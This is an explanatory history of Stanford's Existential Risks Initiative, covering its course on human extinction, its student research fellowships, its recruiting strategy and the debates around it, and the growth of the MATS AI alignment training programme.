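# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative: its theory of change and its talent pipeline

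## How SERI began and what it set out to do, 2019–2020

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a collaboration of faculty and students at Stanford University that tries to lower the chance of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Two professors and a group of students launched it in May 2020. It has mainly worked by recruiting and training people. It has paid students to research these dangers, connected them with mentors and held conferences. Its student organisers also started MATS, a training programme for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers that later became independent.

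An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. SERI has tended to use the two terms interchangeably. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described SERI's goal at its launch as preventing global catastrophic risks, which it explained as risks that threaten to destroy civilisation or wipe out the species. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, a 2026 notice from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), still uses the terms as synonyms. The founders mostly had the stricter meaning in mind. Stephen Luby,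 one of the two professors, told The Stanford Daily that the worst cases short of extinction were ones in which people "lose all our scientific understanding, all our art", with no hope of recovery, a standard that COVID-19 did not meet.

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its work will lead to the results it wants, such as how training students could help prevent a nuclear war. SERI had two, one held by the professors and the other by the student organisers. Both were about field-building, which means enlarging or improving a research field through people, training, funding and institutions, as distinct from doing the research. In 2020 the two theories overlapped enough that nobody had to choose between them.

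### A course on human extinction

Luby is an epidemiologist and professor of medicine. He spent his childhood in Omaha, Nebraska, which had a military air base that he thought especially exposed to Soviet missiles, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). The worry stayed with him, and in medical school it led him towards infectious disease and public health. In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and of the role of computers in nuclear war, to ask whether Edwards would teach a course on preventing human extinction. The two had never met, and Edwards, whom Stanford had just hired, was still living in Ann Arbor. He agreed within half an hour. (Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) puts his joining in 2018.)

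Luby and Edwards first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in the spring of 2019, as part of Stanford's first-year curriculum. They told Stanford News that they had expected 40 students and got almost 100 (*Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, 2020). The next year's class also had about 100 students. Luby started the course because he thought a university that trains future leaders ought to tell them to take the risk of human extinction seriously.

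The syllabus for the second year, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), set out to examine plausible ways humanity could die out, or nearly die out, within the next 100 years. Each student spent the term on one written project about a single threat, first on how it might come about and then on what might reduce it. One student wrote about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another about an AI system with the wrong goals. The readings ranged from journal articles on climate policy to short stories. People give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, which psychologists call availability bias. A nuclear winter does not come easily to mind, and Luby thought fiction could help correct for that.

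### Why these four risks together

The course covered pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction (chiefly climate change) and AI. SERI's mission statement, *Our mission* (2020), lists the same four risks as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, uncontrolled deployments of AI and massive environmental degradation.

Most of the reasons Luby and Edwards gave for grouping the four threats concern how people think. Edwards told Stanford News that much of the class was about why problems of this scale are so hard to think about, since people react by instinct to immediate threats and terrifying possibilities can immobilise them. Luby called catastrophic risk "a thinking problem" that requires forecasting unlikely events with enormous consequences. Optimism and a bias towards the short term get in the way of thinking about any of the four. Edwards and Luby gave each threat only two of the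 19 lectures scheduled for spring 2020 and used the other eleven for topics that cut across all four, such as forecasting, complex systems, the use of stories, and whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner or later.

They also thought the threats called for similar remedies. Luby complained that popular films are about heroes, whereas these are problems of whole societies and people have to work on them collectively. Instead of a "silver bullet", the two professors favored "silver buckshot", meaning many partial measures at once. One of the last lectures covered resilience against several threats together, including "no-regrets" measures. Luby has continued this kind of work. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) describes a bioreactor he is helping to design that would turn waste methane into protein to support fish farming. He values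 it partly as insurance against a food shortage, which more than one kind of disaster could cause.

A third reason is that Luby thought human-caused extinction had become possible in his own lifetime, with nuclear arsenals. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, he traced the coming threats to population growth, environmental destruction and the acceleration of some technologies.

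These are good reasons for teaching the four risks together, but they explain less well why there are only four, because the same biases and need for collective action apply to many lesser disasters. Edwards evidently saw this, since a new undergraduate track that grew out of the course, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", also covered large earthquakes and campaigns of genocide. The original four differed in that they could cause extinction or near-extinction within a century.

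AI fit the course a little less well than the other three subjects, on each of which Luby or Edwards had spent a career. Edwards had written his first book on the military origins of AI, but he told the Anchorage Daily News that he had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, and found that some cared more about a machine as intelligent as a human that might destroy humanity. Descriptions of the course from 2020 differ on which danger it covered. Stanford News wrote of "malevolent uses" of AI, meaning harm caused by the people using it, while The Stanford Daily wrote of "misaligned" AI, meaning harm caused by the goals the system pursues. The lectures covered both.

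### From the course to the launch

Luby told The Stanford Daily that the course had drawn more interest than he and Edwards expected. Then "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy, and the conversations turned to how to build skills in students who wanted to take these risks seriously.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and to act on the answer. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a master's student, was president of its Stanford group. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker with close ties to the movement and a programme on global catastrophic risks. The two approaches seem to have been separate, since the newspaper corrected its article to say that Jeyapragasan had not connected the professors with Open Philanthropy's money.

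Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records a $250,000 grant to Stanford in December 2019, five months before SERI opened. According to Open Philanthropy, Luby and Edwards planned to use it to expand their teaching into student research and a speaker series, the two things SERI offered when it opened. The Anchorage Daily News reports that the professors received more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI, but that figure combines the initial $250,000 with a larger grant made after SERI opened. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* dates the larger grant, $1.5 million over two years, to January 2021.

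SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, with Luby and Edwards as its leaders. It was based at CISAC, a security research centre within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Its other partners were the university's Science, Technology and Society programme (which Edwards directed), Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruists. In June it had around 20 undergraduate members, some from the course and some from Jeyapragasan's group.

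Sources differ on who founded SERI. The *Meet the Team* page of Stanford EA, the effective altruism group, credits Jeyapragasan and the group's members. Physics Today calls Luby a cofounder, and The Stanford Daily described SERI in June 2020 as something that came out of the course. These accounts are compatible, because the professors had the course, the post at CISAC and the grant, while the students did much of the work of designing and running a programme. Jeyapragasan later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, that it was odd for people with about a year's involvement in effective altruism to be doing this work.

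### The first offer

SERI began by offering undergraduates a $7,500 stipend to spend the summer on a research project. Open Philanthropy would fund 10 to 20 projects, or $75,000 to $150,000 in stipends. Every applicant needed a written proposal and a mentor. The Stanford Daily reported in May that students would find their own mentors, but in June that SERI would match them. The programme ran remotely because of the pandemic, for ten weeks from 22 June to 28 August. Students who did not receive a stipend could do a part-time project or attend the speaker series, to which SERI planned to invite prominent people working on catastrophic risks.

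Jeyapragasan said scores of detailed applications had come in, on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, "most of all" in the newspaper's words, climate change. The same article put the cost of accepting everyone at millions of dollars. At $7,500 each, a total in the millions would mean several hundred applicants, so either the number of applications or the total cost is probably imprecise, but demand far exceeded the number of places either way.

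Climate change was a popular topic, but most climate research has nothing to do with extinction. SERI's later guidance for applicants, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, asked for projects that would, "perhaps very slightly", reduce the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and advised students to look at worst cases. A study of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was in scope, but a study of how climate change affects health in California was not. In under 500 words, each proposal also had to set out a small theory of change, explaining who might use the findings, to make which decisions, and how the research would reach those people.

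### Two ideas of how training students would reduce risk

In its 2020 mission statement, SERI said it aimed to encourage students and professors to "produce meaningful work aiming to preserve the future of humanity". It also promised skills, knowledge, contacts and professional pathways to people at Stanford who wanted to reduce existential risks. The statement doesn't make clear whether the main goal was to produce the work or to develop the people, and the founders tended to favor different goals.

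The fullest statement of the faculty's view is an appeal to donors in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. According to the appeal, students arrive at Stanford with direct experience of a pandemic and a changing climate, and know of so many threats that "they risk being paralyzed by hopelessness". Luby and Edwards had concluded from three years of teaching that students respond with energy when the risks are analysed clearly and with solutions in view, and that many "hunger for opportunities" to help. SERI would therefore develop courses and research programmes for students at every level, and teach them the lessons of earlier efforts against such threats. The eventual aim was to produce new experts who would do policy research and influence governments.

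The fundraising appeal dates from 2021 or later, but its central idea was already present at the launch. Edwards told Stanford News in June 2020 that he and Luby had designed the course "to never talk only about the problem", and the last lecture on their syllabus was about the personal paths students might take.

The other half of the faculty's plan was to build an academic subject. CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow who would research existential risk and teach one or two undergraduate courses. It wanted a similar sum towards the salary of Edwards, who had no tenured post. Founders Pledge argued that a prestigious fellowship could also change incentives, since young academics often put off such applied work for fear that others in their discipline will think it undemanding. It hoped that other leading universities would copy Stanford.

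Jeyapragasan had entered Stanford intending to become a doctor, but began to doubt that this was the best way to help people. He searched online for the most impactful careers and found effective altruism. From September 2019 he had a grant to spend 20 hours a week organising the Stanford group. He told 80,000 Hours that a university gathers able and caring people when they are deciding what to do with their lives and are still willing to change their plans. He also believed that persuading someone else to switch careers takes far less time than pursuing a career. He saw preventing extinction as a natural extension of effective altruism, and he helped design the summer programme to immerse ambitious students in a full-time network of people and ideas. Amy Dunphy, another student involved, told The Stanford Daily that the organisers were "really just trying to build a community of people who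 care about these issues".

A summer project with a mentor suited both plans. The professors saw it as research training in a young subject, and the organisers saw it as a trial run at a different career. The plans differed on what should count as success. A student who wrote a good paper on nuclear winter and then went to work in an unrelated business would have added to the academic subject but been a loss to the organisers, who would have counted it as a gain if a student produced nothing of note that summer but took a job in biosecurity three years later.

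Neither plan had much evidence behind it in 2020. The enrolment figures and the many applications showed interest, and the university's news office had selected a few students to quote. One of them, Vinjai Vale, said the course had led to an interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. Founders Pledge found it "plausible" that SERI could persuade students to devote all or part of their careers to these risks, though it relied for its research on Open Philanthropy, which funded SERI. Founders Pledge acknowledged that the claim would be hard to check, because an undergraduate persuaded by SERI might not be able to affect anything for many years, and by then SERI would be only one of many influences on that person's career.

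## Recruiting and training students across several risks, 2020–2021

A talent pipeline is a sequence of programmes that takes people from first interest in a problem to paid work on it. By the summer of 2021 SERI had most of these steps in place. A Stanford student could take the course on human extinction in the first year, join a reading group, attend SERI's conference, spend ten weeks on a research project with a mentor and then look for a job. Jeyapragasan, who by 2022 was SERI's only full-time employee, thought students tended to get lost in the later steps. He told 80,000 Hours that year that someone who wants to be a software engineer can find books of interview questions and internships meant for first-years, but for someone worried about existential risk "the set of concrete actions to take is just much less clear". SERI started the summer programme largely to give such people something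 definite to do.

### SERI's programmes and Stanford EA's

SERI ran these steps with help from Stanford EA. Luby and Edwards taught the course, and SERI's student organisers ran the conference and the summer programme. Stanford EA did much of the personal recruiting in between, offering an introductory "fellowship" (a term of weekly readings and discussion, with no stipend), one-to-one conversations and help with career planning. The same people often worked in both groups. Jeyapragasan wrote in August 2021 that Stanford EA's members had started and run most of SERI's programming.

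The reading groups are hard to assign to either SERI or Stanford EA. Founders Pledge lists four as SERI's: on AI safety, on biosecurity, on existential risk and the social sciences, and on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. But Jeyapragasan, writing as kuhanj in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*, counted the AI safety and *Precipice* groups among Stanford EA's. The overlap matters for judging SERI because the most detailed figures on how students became committed to this work are about Stanford EA.

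For several years Stanford EA held weekly discussions and occasional talks but, by Jeyapragasan's account, gained no new committed members. Its first introductory fellowship put 15 to 20 people into a single weekly discussion, with catered food. One of them stayed involved, mostly because of a friendship with an organiser. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five participants per organiser, and three worked best. In these smaller groups, more people did the reading, organisers could answer each person's objections, and participants got to know the organisers. After that, five to ten Stanford participants usually asked to do more when the fellowship ended, and one to three each quarter became committed organisers.

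That is a large improvement, but besides making its groups smaller, Stanford EA advertised much more, gained organisers and moved online during a pandemic, when students had few other ways to meet people. Small groups also need more organisers. Eighteen participants need one organiser if they all meet together and six if they meet in threes. When Stanford EA opened the online version to the world and 300 people took part in one term, Jeyapragasan found it "pretty chaotic" to organise and staff.

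Participants who wanted to continue could take a more advanced course or join the organising team, then move on to career planning and long conversations with experienced members. Jeyapragasan found that students responded much better to talk of careers than of donations. He also emphasised friendship. The group met for lunch at the same time and place every day, and some organisers lived together. The last step he listed was joining the group's board and running these same activities for newer members. A "committed organiser" was therefore not yet working on pandemics or nuclear weapons, and might never do so.

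### The 2021 conference and the summer projects

SERI's own programmes soon reached well beyond Stanford. SERI held a free online conference on 17 and 18 April 2021, and its *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* invited academics, professionals and students who were keen to work on these risks. The speakers included Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty for the United States. Jeyapragasan's list of question-and-answer sessions, *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* (kuhanj, 2021), also included philosophers, a bioengineer, a careers adviser from 80,000 Hours and several funders. The mix suited an event that was partly a job fair, where SERI wanted students to meet mentors, applicants to meet funders and recruits to meet employers.

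Jeyapragasan put attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries. The event was free and the application took about five minutes, so the figure is mostly evidence that SERI could reach a wide audience. It doesn't measure how many attendees did anything afterwards.

The summer programme was much more demanding. SERI had offered it only to Stanford students in 2020. The next year it accepted applicants from anywhere in the world (SERI 2021), still online and for ten weeks, and Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends. Staff from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, helped to run it because their own summer fellowship was not taking place that year. About 70 people took part. Jeyapragasan estimated that they held a large majority of all internships on existential risk and the long-term future in 2021, though he attributed that partly to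 FHI's absence. FHI had taken 27 fellows the summer before, according to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, so SERI's programme would have been larger even if FHI's had run.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) told applicants that they would not work out "how humanity should govern all of AI" in a ten-week summer project, and that it was rarely excited by a shallow overview of a problem that already had experts. It wanted a narrow question, a specific method, some knowledge of earlier work and an account of the applicant's own doubts. "What government policies would best reduce risks of pandemics?" was too broad. Better proposals included building simple models of how two states bargain in a crisis, to look for ways of preventing rapid escalation, and writing design specifications for screening synthetic DNA orders, so that nobody could easily buy what they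 needed to start a pandemic.

SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine varied projects. One student modelled a global outbreak of a bird flu that spreads between humans, and another worked out balanced diets for a world in which something had blocked out much of the sunlight. Others studied the safety of engineered microbes, public opinion and nuclear risk in India, China's AI policy, and treaties that could make technology races less dangerous. Two were technical projects on how machines learn from people. Climate change, the most popular subject among applicants in 2020, is nearly absent. The closest project is about managing "novel ecosystems" and, judging by its title, has little connection with extinction. SERI selected these nine to showcase, so they are weak evidence of what the other participants worked on.

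### The multiplier argument

In August 2021, Jeyapragasan repeated the multiplier argument in a post of advice for student organisers. The argument holds that changing someone else's career takes far less time than pursuing one's own. A career is about 80,000 hours (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), so an organiser who wins over a few people could achieve more than by doing the work directly.

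An illustrative calculation shows the appeal of recruiting. Suppose an organiser spends 4,000 hours on it, which is two years of full-time work and close to what Jeyapragasan estimated for himself, and ten people change their careers as a result. At 80,000 hours per career, those ten careers total 800,000 hours. The organiser breaks even if only 0.5% of those hours, or ten 40-hour weeks per recruit, go to work that is as valuable as the organiser's own would have been and that would not have happened otherwise.

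This calculation leaves out other people's time, among other things. If eight other organisers each gave ten hours a week over the same two years, the total would rise to 12,000 hours. Some of the ten recruits would also have ended up in the same careers anyway. Jeyapragasan guessed that this might be true of about half of his group's most committed members, which would leave five. Some people also leave. If those five each did the new work for only five years, they would put in 50,000 hours between them, and 24% of those hours would have to be a real gain. The effort might still be worthwhile, but 24% is far more than 0.5%, and it doesn't yet count the hours of the mentors, who would otherwise be doing research.

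The sum also treats people as interchangeable. If a few people do most of the good in a field, a single outstanding biosecurity researcher could justify the whole effort, while ten recruits badly suited to the work might not. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he and other organisers had made the mistake of not accounting for this. It may be better for an organiser to spend a month helping one very promising student than to run another introductory course.

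Jeyapragasan encouraged groups to get their members excited about community building, for the same multiplier reason. But recruiting is useful only if someone it brings in, directly or through other recruits, eventually does the research or writes the policy. A long chain of recruiters makes the multiplier argument look stronger while delaying when anyone can check it.

### What donors had to go on

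Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors because it too hoped that training students would create a pipeline of experts. It added that few organisations worked on these risks and that SERI was still a "start up", so a donor could have an unusually large influence on what it became. It also thought the reputations of Stanford and CISAC would give SERI credibility and access to policymakers. Colin Kahl, until recently a co-director of CISAC, had become a senior official in the US Defense Department, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. These examples are evidence about CISAC rather than SERI, and Rice's fellowship came decades before SERI existed.

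Founders Pledge had doubts about measuring effects that would be slow and diffuse. It also warned that a young organisation with little track record might be riskier to fund than an established institute.

The figures from 2021 could do little to settle those doubts. The counts of 70 interns and 1,000 conference guests only measure participation. The figure closest to an outcome is Jeyapragasan's estimate that about ten people had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being "super dedicated" to careers guided by it. He listed that among Stanford EA's achievements, and it describes what students intended to do, some of them years before they would start work. All of these figures come from the organisers, and none has a comparison group. SERI had far more applicants than places in 2020, so it could easily have formed a rough comparison group by asking the applicants it had narrowly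 rejected, a few years later, what they were doing.

### "Bad omens" and the factory of impact

Other student groups in effective altruism were also growing quickly, and some people in the movement were unhappy about it. In *Bad omens in current community building*, Hawking (2022) argued that groups were judging themselves by how many "highly engaged" members they produced, which led them to persuade people when they should have been explaining things. Hawking had come across organisers who read introductory talks from a script and logged private conversations in a contacts database without asking.

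Hawking worried about which students the groups were putting off, and imagined two at their first meeting. Alice has heard plenty of clever arguments from people with strange ideas, so she raises an objection. The organisers thank her and carry on as if she hadn't. Bob has no idea what to do with his life and is delighted to be told. A busy organiser who needs more members will spend the next week talking to Bob rather than Alice. If every group does the same, the movement slowly loses the people who are best at noticing its mistakes. The organisers may never find out, because people who leave after one meeting seldom explain why.

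Hawking was writing about student groups in general, but some of this fits what Jeyapragasan had recommended nine months earlier. Jeyapragasan had suggested that the number of highly engaged members planning high-impact careers was a useful measure of a group's success. He had offered other groups the script of his introductory talk and was setting up a database to keep in touch with members who had drifted away. But he had also told organisers to learn the counter-arguments and to keep asking what does the most good, and Hawking's evidence was thin, consisting mainly of four friends' stories and Hawking's own.

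Hawking suggested that in AI safety, one person who works on the problem might be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who find it important but not enough to change jobs. Hawking conceded that in government it is less obvious that one devoted member is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought about the ideas and know whom to call. If this is right, intensive recruiting suits AI research better than it suits nuclear or pandemic policy, where much depends on officials who will never join a movement.

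80,000 Hours asked Jeyapragasan about the criticism a couple of weeks after it appeared, and he agreed with much of it. He said that students who run a group alongside a degree have little time to study the arguments properly, and that it is understandable to want more people working on neglected problems. He would rather have members who thought hard about how to do good than tell people whatever was most likely to get them working on a particular problem. He also thought people could be useful without accepting all of effective altruism. He still defended some persuasion, because a sound argument is often not enough to change what people do.

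He also admitted that he had tried to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact", with very big programmes and as much outreach as possible. He regretted that the most committed members got too little help as a result. Hawking's complaint was slightly different, since spending more time on committed members would have helped Bob, but Alice would still have left. The dispute has continued since then. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) objected to the Centre for Effective Altruism's emphasis on growth on the grounds that the movement may have become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

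### Programmes modelled on SERI

Founders Pledge had hoped that administrators elsewhere would copy SERI, but what copying there was seems to have come mainly through the student organisers' network. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the 2021 conference was a big part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), and in August 2021 he expected another initiative at Harvard and MIT within the year. EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* describes CERI as a network of academics and students, with Open Philanthropy funding its fellowship. The fellowship closely resembled SERI's. In 2022 CERI offered ten paid weeks of mentored research, open to undergraduates, and advertised its AI places as a way for people to test whether they were suited to such research.

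It is harder to say how much of this SERI caused. FHI's 2020 fellowship had already given young researchers a project, a mentor and each other's company. Its organisers began planning it in January or February 2020, before SERI launched. The Chicago School of Existential Risk offers a similar twelve-week summer programme on AI and biosecurity, and could have taken the idea from any of these programmes.

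CERI later became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which still covered several risks in 2023. Its fellows that summer heard talks on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change, including one by Edwards. ERA surveyed their satisfaction afterwards, but it was too early to learn anything about their careers. The fellows gave an average of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained and 7.1 for research skills, and many wanted more training in the methods their own projects needed. Many rated the other fellows as the most important part of the programme.

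## Training AI alignment researchers, 2021–2022

Late in 2021, some of SERI's organisers started a programme that dealt only with AI. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Newcomers to the field found it far easier to learn about the problem than to start working on it, a difficulty Jeyapragasan saw among students generally.

The effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, already ran a good introductory online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In the summer of 2021 the course had 168 participants. Each week for seven weeks, they read for about two hours and met in small groups for an hour and a half, roughly 25 hours in total. They could then spend about ten hours on their own project. Graduates knew the main arguments and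 who was working on what, but usually had no supervisor or income for going further. SERI's organisers wanted to help them move from a reading group to a part-time or full-time job in the field.

### The 2021 trial

They called the new programme ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. For the trial, they asked the course's discussion group leaders to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people suggested. SERI paid those it chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. They worked through a reading list by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and the trial's only mentor. Each also wrote a clearer explanation of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and added some ideas of their own.

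The organisers published these pieces in December and invited comments. Hubinger judged them and decided who could go on to the main stage, in which participants spent two months researching a problem from Hubinger's list, alone or in a team. Reading one post takes a mentor much less time than supervising someone for two months. This test showed whether a person could understand and explain other people's research, but it was weaker evidence of whether they could do their own.

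Ryan Kidd, an Australian physicist who took part in the pilot and later became co-director of MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety in 2026 that the pilot ended up with five people and was "pretty informal". The organisers had expected 10 to 15 posts, so perhaps a third to a half of the writers were accepted.

The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. They offered to discuss why they chose this focus but gave no reason at the time. They may have chosen it because Hubinger was the only mentor. Theory is also easier to try for ten hours a week, because it needs no computing budget.

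### The theory of change

Open Philanthropy backed the programme, and the organisers invited Kidd to help run a larger round. They announced that round in April 2022 in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), which gave a much more explicit theory of change than anything SERI had published about its earlier work.

They started from the view that alignment research was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on what the problem was or how to attack it. No one could tell which research agenda would succeed, so MATS would support many and "decorrelate failure". If six agendas each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 47%. If all six rest on the same assumption, that chance may be little better than 10%.

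The benefit therefore depends on how different the agendas are. The six mentors listed for the summer came from a range of places, including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. But Kidd, who picked them, told Into AI Safety that he had mostly chosen people whose writing had influenced him or who were around the Berkeley office where he spent his time. He later decided that this was a "very arbitrary" way to steer a field and set up a committee of experts to advise on mentors.

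The organisers also believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that a reading list alone was worse for many people. They thought scholars could partly make up for the mentor's time by working as research assistants. They generally preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda for the first few months, but hoped they would eventually pursue their own agendas and mentor others.

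They offered no evidence for the claim about mentoring, though it is plausible because doctoral students learn in much the same way. But scholars got less individual attention than "one-to-one" suggests. The summer programme had 31 scholars and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, a profile of a former scholar. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, told applicants for the following winter to expect one or two hours a week with their mentor. Over eight full-time weeks, that is at most 16 hours out of 320. An hour with the right mentor can change the direction of a week's work, but scholars spent far more time with one another, so any success the programme had may owe as much to their peers as to their mentors.

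Mentor time was, in the organisers' view, the limiting constraint on the whole programme. This belief shaped the selection process more than any other. Each mentor set their own questions, and anyone applying to three mentors had to answer three sets. Mentors could leave the programme whenever they liked. The organisers said they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. A weak scholar takes up a mentor's time every week for two months, while turning away a strong applicant costs the programme little if another is waiting. (It costs more if the place then stays empty.)

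Later evidence on the constraint is mixed. Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in 2026, and *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* includes a summary of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that points to the same shortage of senior people. But Kidd also said that 275 people had applied to mentor in a single summer programme, that MATS had turned down about 80% of them, and that at least 100 of the mentors it rejects are good enough. By then, MATS seems to have been short of both mentors and the capacity to use them.

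### Money, contacts and a place to work

The organisers thought there was "a large population" of possible alignment researchers who had the talent but lacked a mentor, peers to discuss research with, the money to try, or the willingness to take the risk. They again gave no figures, but much of the summer programme was an attempt to remove these barriers.

The programme began online on 6 June 2022 with four weeks of reading and discussion, at about ten hours a week. From 4 to 15 July each scholar did a research sprint with a mentor to see whether they suited each other. Those who did well then spent eight weeks in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. They received $6,000 for completing the training and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the programme. The programme also covered housing, office space and other expenses. This was generous for a student, but no money came until mid-July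 and most of it came in mid-September, which could have been hard for someone without savings.

The strict selection worked against this aim. Ideal applicants already knew as much as the AGI Safety Fundamentals course teaches, had done technical research and strongly wanted a career in alignment. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS has always picked "the best people" over the people it could change most. The best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so this policy gives up some counterfactual impact, meaning change that would not have happened without the programme. Kidd argues that the strongest people become mentors and research leaders soonest, which then lets the field take in more of everyone else. The new process did suit people without contacts in one respect, because anyone could answer a mentor's questions, whereas entry to the 2021 trial had depended on a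 recommendation.

Finally, the organisers hoped that scholars who shared housing and offices would form a community and develop new ideas together. This was the only claim they supported with experience, saying they had already seen promising collaboration among the first group. Lightcone, which ran a shared office in Berkeley and hosted many MATS scholars there, gave a less encouraging account. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which explains why Lightcone closed the office in early 2023, a staff member wrote that people there "did not do much to invest in each other" and that few new projects had come out of the office, except among people who already knew each other well. The staff member made an exception for some of the people working on shard theory, an alignment agenda that MATS supported. Both accounts are impressions, but Lightcone's is less self-serving because Lightcone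 was criticising its own project.

### From one mentor to 17

MATS grew quickly, from one mentor in the trial to six listed in April 2022 and 17 listed that October for the winter cohort. The number of scholars rose from five to 31 and then to 58. The last figure is from another MATS profile, *Jesse Hoogland*. The winter programme kept the same stipends and offered some scholars two more months. One of the 17 mentors was Vivek Hebbar, whom Kidd later counted among MATS's alumni, so at least one scholar soon became a mentor, which was a goal of the theory of change.

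The word "theory" also no longer described many scholars' work. Neel Nanda, one of the new mentors, supervised research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, which involves many experiments. Owain Evans's scholars tested how much information language models had about their own situation.

SERI had made its 2021 conference easy to join, but Kidd, Warlop and Smith warned that the questions for the winter cohort could be "quite hard" and that one strong application might count for more than several moderate ones. Stanford EA had hoped that its members would go on to recruit others. The organisers now made a similar multiplier argument, hoping that scholars would go on to train other researchers.

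MATS could be selective partly because student groups and introductory courses were still recruiting widely, which gave it more good applicants to choose from. In 2023 MATS itself advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety chat groups, online forums and job boards, so it mostly reached people who were already interested.

### Whether the field was growing too fast

Kidd recalled a memo circulating against "mass movement building" in AI safety. One worry was that people who didn't know enough would publish bad ideas and the public would adopt them. Another was that in so young a field, the research directions early programmes favoured could have a lasting influence. Kidd disagreed with some of the first point but took the second seriously, as the programme had just gone from about 30 participants to having funding for 60. The second worry was one reason for the committee on mentors.

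Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered three criticisms of programmes like MATS, including that they trained more people than there were jobs for. He replied that alumni were creating jobs themselves, citing Apollo Research and two other new teams or organisations. He expected more employers and funders to appear as interest in AI grew. He also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills that would help them get an alignment job later.

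That last standard is lenient, because almost anyone who stays in a technical career gains some useful skill. In the short run, the critics had a point. The winter announcement had suggested that scholars could apply to either of two funds for independent research. One was the FTX Future Fund, whose backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed the next month. Kidd himself said in 2026 that "everyone" had moved to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few had found jobs, as if it had all happened "two years too soon".

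A more serious criticism was that MATS might make AI more dangerous, because people who learned about AI through the program might go on to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Kidd replied that the typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and would probably have worked in AI anyway. Only 10% were undergraduates. He added that MATS paid less than an industry internship and asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

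Kidd also estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities research had little effect. He thought a cohort was very unlikely to lose five people to capabilities research, but by his estimate, producing one additional safety researcher would make up for that loss.

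The estimate is a guess about typical people, and some critics worry more about exceptional ones. Another member of Lightcone's staff thought that people concerned about AI risk had produced a very substantial share of the progress towards AGI, and that their ideas and communities had played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, the harm done by one gifted alumnus who starts a leading AI company could outweigh many ordinary successes, and a programme that tries to pick the very best people is more likely than most to train such a person.

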